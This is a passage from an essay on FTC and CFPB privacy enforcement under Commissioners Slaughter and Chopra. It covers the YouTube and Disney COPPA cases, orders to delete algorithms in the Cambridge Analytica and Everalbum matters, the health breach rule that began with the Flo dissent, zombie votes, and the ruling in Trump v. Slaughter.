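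YouTube's corrections are also evidence against Slaughter's worry that it would ignore false labels. It found and fixed hundreds of them on a major partner's videos, although no order required it to look. But it evidently didn't fix all of them. At an agency workshop in January 2026, the FTC's chairman said that YouTube "did not prevent" the collection of children's data from the mislabeled videos, according to the FTC's transcript (2026). A duty to check would have let the FTC ask whether YouTube had done enough, but the 2019 order let YouTube decide how hard to look.

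The Disney case provides very little evidence about small and foreign channels, which were Slaughter's main concern. Tubefilter's *Disney fined $10 million for failing to label YouTube videos* describes cases of children's videos without the proper label as rare. But Slaughter had predicted that the FTC would seldom catch small channels, so cases would be rare whether she was right or wrong.

The Disney order provides part of the safeguard Slaughter wanted, a check for children's videos that uploaders haven't labeled, but makes Disney responsible for it instead of YouTube. Disney must run a program to review whether its videos need the children's label. The FTC allows it to stop if YouTube begins determining the ages of all its users or no longer lets uploaders label videos as made for kids. The National Law Review's *Court Approves Order Requiring Disney to Pay $10MM* (2026) reports that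 a judge approved these terms. The three Republicans who voted for the case therefore also saw a technical fix by YouTube as better than relying on each uploader. Their fix would identify which viewers are children, rather than which videos are for children, as Slaughter's would.

### Deleting algorithms

Chopra listed the increased value of Google's prediction algorithm among the gains that his YouTube estimate left out. The algorithm had been learning from children's data, and he noted that this "will not be reversed." YouTube uses viewing history to choose recommendations. Data from children made the algorithm better at keeping them watching, which produced more data. YouTube would keep this improvement even if it later deleted the data. A competitor that obeyed COPPA could not have improved its recommendations in the same way.

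An order to delete such an algorithm is now usually called algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with making a wrongdoer give up money. Neither Chopra nor Slaughter invented this remedy. The FTC had already required it in the Cambridge Analytica affair, where deleting the data alone would not have been enough.

Aleksandr Kogan, the developer who collected the data, used an app to ask about 250,000 to 270,000 Facebook users survey questions. Phillips explains in *Opinion of the Commission* that Kogan used their answers and their Facebook "likes" to train an algorithm that could predict personality from likes alone. Kogan then applied it to 50 to 65 million of their friends, who had never seen the survey. Anyone with the algorithm could then score a new person's personality from their likes, without the original data.

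On July 24, 2019, the FTC accepted settlements requiring Kogan and Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive, to destroy the data and the algorithms derived from it. The FTC reported a 5–0 vote, so Slaughter and Chopra both voted for the settlements. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and never answered the complaint. The FTC's *Final Order* against it, issued that November, covers "any algorithms or equations" that came even partly from the data. Hunton reported that the vote on that order was also unanimous.

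| Date | Case | Vote | Did the FTC require deletion of algorithms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 24, 2019 | Kogan and Nix | 5–0 | Yes |
| July 24, 2019 | Facebook | 3–2 | No |
| September 4, 2019 | YouTube | 3–2 | No |
| November 25, 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | 5–0 | Yes |
| January 11, 2021 | Everalbum | 5–0 | Yes |

The FTC made two individuals, a bankrupt company and a photo app company delete algorithms, but let Facebook and Google keep theirs. This fits Chopra's complaint that the agency was harder on small firms, but the cases also differed legally. Simons and Wilson argued that COPPA specifically allows companies to run analytics on children's content, and that treating better recommendations as an unlawful gain was "highly speculative." Google had also trained its recommendation system on much other data. Deleting everything built with children's data might have meant deleting the whole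 system, which would have been a far harsher remedy than the one Kogan faced.

Chopra (2020), in *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, made the general case for deletion to a forum of privacy regulators that December. A company that sells facial recognition improves its product by collecting more faces, so it has a reason to collect them quickly and deal with the law later. If a regulator then only tells it to ask for consent in future, the company keeps an algorithm it improved illegally. Chopra wanted the company to forfeit or delete the algorithm and its customers released from their contracts. He thought a company could sometimes, but not always, go back to a version from before the violation.

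A month later, the FTC announced its settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. In February 2017, Everalbum added a feature, on by default, that used facial recognition to organize photos (Haislmaier, 2021). The FTC alleged that Everalbum broke promises that users could opt out of facial recognition and have their photos deleted. Everalbum was also using people's photos to improve software that its Paravision business sold to security and air travel companies. The order required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' biometric information. All five commissioners supported the settlement, according to All Global News.

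In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2021) called this "an important course correction" and contrasted it with the YouTube and Facebook settlements, but did not mention Cambridge Analytica. Haislmaier and the law firm Perkins Coie both thought Everalbum appeared to be the first settlement of its kind, but the Kogan settlement had contained the same requirement more than a year earlier. Everalbum may still have been the first company to accept it in a settlement. Because Everalbum was an operating business with a product to lose, the order was a more serious warning to other companies than an order against a bankrupt one.

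Everalbum paid no penalty and, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*, neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC couldn't have fined it for a first violation of Section 5. Chopra regretted this and wanted the FTC to write a rule that would allow fines. He still supported the order, even though he had condemned the Sunday Riley settlement for having no money and no admission. The difference must be that Everalbum had to give up something valuable it had gained from the violation.

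Slaughter, by then the agency's acting chair, took up the remedy the next month. In *Acting FTC Chair Slaughter Speaks on Protecting Privacy and Data Security*, she pointed out that the FTC routinely makes companies give up money they earned by deceiving customers. She wanted the agency to do the same with data and the algorithms companies build from it. This is particularly useful against free services, where refunds do little. She also wanted companies to notify the people they had deceived.

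In *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, Slaughter, Kopec and Batal (2021) called the remedy innovative but cited the Cambridge Analytica order alongside Everalbum's. They based the FTC's authority on its power to order relief reasonably tailored to a violation. Perkins Coie had noticed a possible weakness in the Everalbum complaint, which suggested that the company had built its technology with improperly obtained data but did not charge it with breaking the law by doing so. A company that fought the case could have argued that the remedy went beyond the charges. Everalbum settled and Cambridge Analytica defaulted, so neither case shows how a court would have responded.

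### Bans and tests

Slaughter had been speaking about algorithms since at least January 2020, when her *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (Slaughter, 2020) discussed wrongful arrests and biased risk scores in criminal justice. The 2021 article of the same name is more systematic and describes three common flaws in algorithm design: faulty inputs, faulty conclusions and a failure to test properly. Amazon used faulty inputs when it trained a hiring tool on résumés that came mostly from men. The tool discriminated against women, and Amazon abandoned it before using it.

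Even a well-designed algorithm can cause three further harms, according to the article. It can discriminate by proxy, for example if a lender uses zip codes that closely track race. It can help companies collect more data to capture people's attention, and it can help a dominant company keep out competitors.

Slaughter and her coauthors then looked for existing laws that could apply to these harms. If a company claims without evidence that its software can identify good employees, the FTC can charge it with deception. Secretly recording people to supply data for an algorithm could be an unfair practice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lenders whose use of proxies results in discrimination, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires companies that screen tenants to take reasonable steps to be accurate. Slaughter and her coauthors acknowledged that unfairness is an imperfect tool, because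 its legal test adds hurdles to the already complicated question of what injury a biased outcome caused.

Chopra usually started from the company's business model and its market power. In the YouTube case, he was concerned that illegally collected data had strengthened Google's hold over children's video and the people who make it. He and Slaughter differed mostly in emphasis, since her article also covers market power and his December 2020 remarks discuss racial bias at length. They also had similar views on penalties and admissions of liability. In October 2020 remarks, reproduced in NYU's *FTC Data Privacy Enforcement*, Slaughter included admissions among the possible remedies and asked the FTC's economists to estimate how much companies gain from breaking the law. Chopra had criticized the Facebook settlement for lacking such an estimate.

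They differed more on facial recognition. Chopra called the current technology "fundamentally flawed" and supported city and state bans and moratoria. He cited federal research in which the software produced false matches for people of Asian and African descent 10 to 100 times as often as for white people. In her February 2021 speech, Slaughter cited similar evidence and promised to look harder for violations of the law, but she did not call for a moratorium.

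The two also seem to have disagreed about how much testing can accomplish. Federal rules generally bar lenders, except in mortgages, from asking borrowers about their race or sex, but make an exception for lenders that want to test their own compliance. Very few lenders use the exception. Slaughter wanted the FTC to encourage them to use it, and to treat testing and fixing the problems it revealed as strong evidence of good faith. Chopra thought that discriminatory effects in facial recognition were difficult to identify at any one time. When a company broke the law by selling a faulty system, he thought one of the only practical remedies was to ban it from offering that technology again. The two views are compatible because they concern different products, but Slaughter's approach would let a lender keep using a flawed algorithm while fixing it, whereas Chopra wanted to take flawed facial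 recognition off the market.

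## From dissent to majority, and Chopra's move to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Joe Biden named Slaughter acting chair of the FTC in January 2021, the day after he became president. The Democrats still didn't control the commission, because Simons's departure at the end of the month left two commissioners from each party, and a tied vote fails. Chopra was also waiting to move to the CFPB. Before taking office, Biden had announced that he would nominate Chopra to run the bureau, according to the Native American Financial Services Association's *Senate Confirms Rohit Chopra to Lead CFPB* (2021).

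As acting chair, Slaughter could direct the staff but needed a Republican vote for any formal action. In March she set up a group to write new rules that would let the FTC fine first-time offenders, and the *AMG* decision in April made such rules more important.

Lina Khan, an antitrust scholar, joined the commission as chair on June 15 and gave the Democrats a third vote. Their majority lasted less than four months, until Chopra left on October 8. The Senate Banking Committee had deadlocked on his nomination in March, and the full Senate did not advance it until September 21, by 49 votes to 48, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Director Nomination Advances in the US Senate* (2021). If the Senate had confirmed him in the spring, Khan's arrival would have left the commission split 2–2.

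### Flo Health and the breach rule

One of the majority's policies began as a dissent. On January 13, 2021, a week before Biden took office, the FTC announced a settlement with Flo Health, whose app tracks menstruation and fertility. According to the complaint, Flo had promised to keep users' health information private and then shared it with Facebook, Google and others. The settlement required Flo to tell its users about the charges, the first time the FTC had ordered such a notice in a privacy case.

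Chopra and Slaughter (2021), in *Joint Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra and Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, welcomed the notice but dissented in part. They thought Flo had also broken the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires certain companies that hold personal health records to tell users and the FTC about a breach. The FTC had issued the rule more than a decade earlier but had never enforced it.

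They based their argument on the rule's definitions. A "health care provider" includes anyone who furnishes health care services or supplies, and Flo marketed itself as a "health assistant." It stored identifiable health information that it had not secured by a government-approved method. The information could come from several sources, because users could sync Flo with other apps. The rule defines a "breach of security" as someone acquiring the information without the user's authorization, so giving it to Facebook counted even though nobody had hacked anything. This last step follows the definition closely, but the claim that Flo was a health care provider is the hardest to accept, since few people would describe a period tracker that way.

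Phillips called this use of the rule "novel." Chopra and Slaughter replied that any use of it would be, since the FTC had never brought a case under it. They accepted that if Flo hadn't known it was breaking the rule, the FTC might not be able to fine it, but said the FTC could still charge it. Phillips also thought the FTC should require notices only when they help people protect themselves, and doubted that everyone would read them. Chopra and Slaughter answered that Flo's users could switch to another app. They agreed that a notice is no substitute for admissions of liability or limits on data collection.

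Eight months later, on September 15, 2021, Slaughter and Chopra were in the majority when the commission voted 3–2 to adopt the *Statement of the Commission on Breaches by Health Apps* (2021). The statement follows the same reasoning as the Flo dissent and repeats one of its sentences almost word for word. For example, it says a blood sugar app is covered if users type in their own readings and the app takes only dates from the phone's calendar. The commission warned that it would enforce the rule, with penalties of $43,792 per violation per day. The warning would make it harder for companies to claim ignorance later.

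In *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, Slaughter (2021) traced the policy to the Flo dissent and was "gratified" that a majority now agreed. She also stressed that the policy did not change the law, and that she wanted rules to make companies collect less data in the first place.

Phillips and Wilson dissented, calling the statement an "end run" around a review of the rule that the FTC had opened in May 2020, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FTC Issues Policy Statement Expanding Interpretation of Health Breach Notification Rule’s Scope* (2021). In that review, the FTC had asked the public whether to change the rule's definitions and what to do about health apps. The objection was a good one, because if the rule plainly covered apps like Flo, it is odd that the FTC was still asking and that companies had sent it only four breach notices in over ten years.

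The first enforcement came on February 1, 2023, against GoodRx, which offers prescription discounts and telehealth visits. The FTC alleged that GoodRx had uploaded lists of people who bought particular medications, such as heart drugs, to Facebook to show them ads. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million and to permanently stop sharing health data for advertising. The vote was 4–0, with Wilson in favor.

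More than 55 million people had used GoodRx's site or apps since 2017, so the penalty came to less than three cents per user. That looks small by the standard Chopra had applied to Facebook and Google, though the FTC's announcement included no estimate of what GoodRx had gained. But the ban on sharing was a real limit on the use of data, which Slaughter and Chopra had failed to get from Facebook.

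Wilson's vote doesn't show that Republicans had accepted the Flo reading. GoodRx received purchase records from pharmacy benefit managers, which handle drug coverage for insurers, so it was closer to what the rule originally covered than an app that relies on information its users enter. The law firm Wiley's *What to Expect from New FTC Leadership on Digital Health Care* similarly notes that Republican commissioners had backed a case under the original rule, but that Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in 2025, voted against the 2024 amendments.

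With those amendments, the FTC wrote the 2021 reading into the rule itself and extended it to most health and wellness apps, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Finalizes Expansion of Health Breach Notification Rule's Broad Applicability* (2024). The reading therefore survived when the commission withdrew the policy statement on September 9, 2026. One reason the FTC gave in its *Rescission of Policy Statement* was that the 2024 rule had superseded the statement, and it would need another rulemaking to undo the 2024 changes. The duty to notify remains, though the headline of Johnson's *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach* (2026) could suggest otherwise.

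It is less clear how hard the current commission will enforce the rule, though it still brings health privacy cases. In July 2026 it sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers, alleging that the company shared patients' data with advertisers, a claim the company called "baseless" (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*).

### The votes Chopra left behind

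The Senate confirmed Chopra by 50 votes to 48 on September 30, 2021 (The Hill, *Senate confirms Chopra to lead Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*). No Republican voted for him. His departure left the FTC split 2–2 until Alvaro Bedoya took the seat in May 2022, but some votes Chopra had cast before leaving still counted after he left.

Commissioners usually vote by email. The FTC wouldn't release its voting rules, so Politico's *‘Zombies’ to the rescue* (2021) reconstructed the procedure from interviews with current and former staff. A motion expires after a month if nobody seconds it. If someone does, it stays open for another thirty days and passes once a third commissioner votes for it. The rules did not mention commissioners who left before voting finished. Chopra cast at least 20 votes shortly before leaving, so Khan and Slaughter could still add theirs to reach the three needed.

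On October 25, the FTC announced a policy statement requiring some companies to get its approval for future mergers. The 3–2 majority included a vote Chopra had cast before leaving for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Phillips and Wilson protested that two sitting commissioners had joined "a zombie vote" by the head of another agency.

Chopra said he had voted under "long-standing agency procedures." The FTC said its policy let a commissioner's vote count for at least a month after departure and pointed to two earlier examples. JD Supra's *Dawn of the FTC Zombie Votes* also describes the policy as old, but its use on this scale as new. There was also a practical case for counting the votes, since Chopra had studied these matters and voted while in office, and Senate delay would otherwise have stopped the agency from acting on them.

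The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021), a business lobby, made the legal case against the practice in a letter to Khan. The FTC's published rules require a majority of the "participating" commissioners, and Chopra was no longer a commissioner. The FTC Act also forbids commissioners from holding another job. In 2019 the Supreme Court had ruled in *Yovino v. Rizo* that an appeals court could not count the vote of a judge who died before it issued its decision, partly because judges may change their minds until then. The Chamber also found that both of the FTC's examples were unanimous decisions in which the departed member's vote made no difference, and that in one of them the member had not taken part.

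The critics' argument seems stronger. Slaughter and Chopra had spent two years publishing dissents that could, in principle, persuade a colleague, but nobody could persuade Chopra to change a vote after he had left. *"Zombie" Voting at the Federal Trade Commission*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, concludes that the practice may have complied with the FTC's internal rules but would probably not have survived a challenge to a binding order. The merger statement was safer because it only announced how the agency intended to act. William Kovacic, a former Republican chairman of the FTC, told Politico that the statement would be difficult to challenge in court.

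It is uncertain how often the late votes decided an outcome. Only one case was known by November 8, 2021. When the Chamber sued for the voting records in July 2022, it alleged at least 20, according to JURIST's *US Chamber of Commerce sues Federal Trade Commission* (2022). That figure matches the number of votes Chopra reportedly cast, not all of which necessarily broke ties. Senator Jerry Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to ban the practice (Senate Republican Policy Committee, 2022).

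Kovacic mainly worried that policies made this way wouldn't last. He asked why the Democrats didn't wait for Bedoya, who might arrive by the end of the year. Bedoya didn't arrive until May, so waiting would have delayed them about seven months. But the health app policy supports Kovacic's general point, since a later commission got rid of the statement in half a page but left the regulation in force.

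### One director instead of five commissioners

As the CFPB's sole director, Chopra could open a case, settle it or issue a rule without anyone else's vote. The bureau can also seek penalties for a first violation of the laws it enforces, which the FTC usually can't. But it covers only consumer finance, so Chopra had no authority over most of what Facebook and YouTube do.

At the CFPB, Chopra went back to the problem of repeat offenders. In April 2022 the bureau sued the credit reporting company TransUnion for violating a 2017 order and named a former executive, John Danaher, as a defendant. Chopra had wanted the FTC to consider this kind of case against Facebook's executives. In June 2024 the bureau used its powers under the Consumer Financial Protection Act to create a public registry of nonbank financial companies under orders for breaking consumer law. Larger companies that the bureau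 supervised also had to name an executive to report each year on whether they were complying with the orders.

Chopra's approach to algorithms relied on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Slaughter had also cited in her work on them. In May 2022 the CFPB told lenders that they must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithm is too complex for them to explain. In September 2023 it added that a lender can't pick the closest reason from a standard form if it isn't the real one. A lender that doesn't know why its model rejected someone therefore can't lawfully use the model for that decision. Chopra had taken a similar position on facial recognition at the FTC, where he wanted flawed systems off the market.

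The data broker measure came last, in December 2024, when the CFPB proposed to treat companies that sell information such as people's income or credit history as credit reporting agencies. The Fair Credit Reporting Act would then have restricted whom they could sell to and for what purpose.

In 2025, after the change of president, the bureau reversed most of this. It dropped the TransUnion case, withdrew the data broker proposal and rescinded the registry. A single director can act much faster than a commissioner who needs two more votes, and a successor can reverse those actions just as fast. The duty to explain a credit denial remains, because Congress put it in the statute and Chopra's guidance only explained how it applied to algorithms.

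### Two removals and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Trump dismissed Chopra on February 1, 2025, with about twenty months left in his five-year term. Chopra had little ground for a lawsuit because the Supreme Court had held in *Seila Law v. CFPB* in June 2020 that the president may remove the bureau's director at will. Biden had relied on the same power in January 2021 when he asked Trump's appointee to resign, which opened the job for Chopra.

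Slaughter had stronger formal protection against removal. The FTC Act allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a case about an FTC commissioner. Trump dismissed her and Bedoya on March 18 without alleging any of these grounds, telling them that keeping them on would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, but the Supreme Court suspended that ruling while it considered the case.

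On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them. Because the Constitution gives that power to the president, he concluded, the president must be able to remove the people who use it. The Court overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, accused the majority of endorsing "total executive control," as quoted in ABC News' *In major blow to independent agencies, Supreme Court upholds Trump firing* (2026).

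The Court struck down the limit on removal, but the law still allows no more than three FTC commissioners from the same party. ABC News's report that presidents can now pack such agencies with members of one party is therefore only partly right for the FTC. However, a president can fire the minority members and leave their seats empty, which has the same effect on votes.

Removing Slaughter probably changed few outcomes. When the commission was down to two Republicans, the law firm Reed Smith pointed out that her single vote could not have stopped them. After Trump fired her, Slaughter said that removing opposition commissioners might not change what the majority could do, but would change whether anyone held it accountable. The public knows the weaknesses of the YouTube and Facebook settlements in such detail partly because Slaughter and Chopra, who had seen the confidential evidence, could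 publish their objections and stay in office.

Slaughter and Chopra could turn their Flo dissent into policy because they still held their seats when the presidency changed hands. Republicans also held seats under Biden, and when the FTC withdrew the health app statement in 2026, it cited the dissents Phillips and Wilson had written in 2021 as evidence that the policy had been contentious. The vote to withdraw it was unanimous, and the commission had no Democrats left to write a dissent that a later commission could cite.

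The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require a supermajority, so that an agency could act only with the consent of a minority member. If the FTC had needed four votes in 2019, Slaughter and Chopra could have blocked the Facebook settlement. They could not have forced the majority to sue, so Facebook might have stayed under the 2012 order with no penalty. If a president refused to fill the minority's seats, a four-vote rule would also stop the agency from acting, which would benefit companies under investigation.
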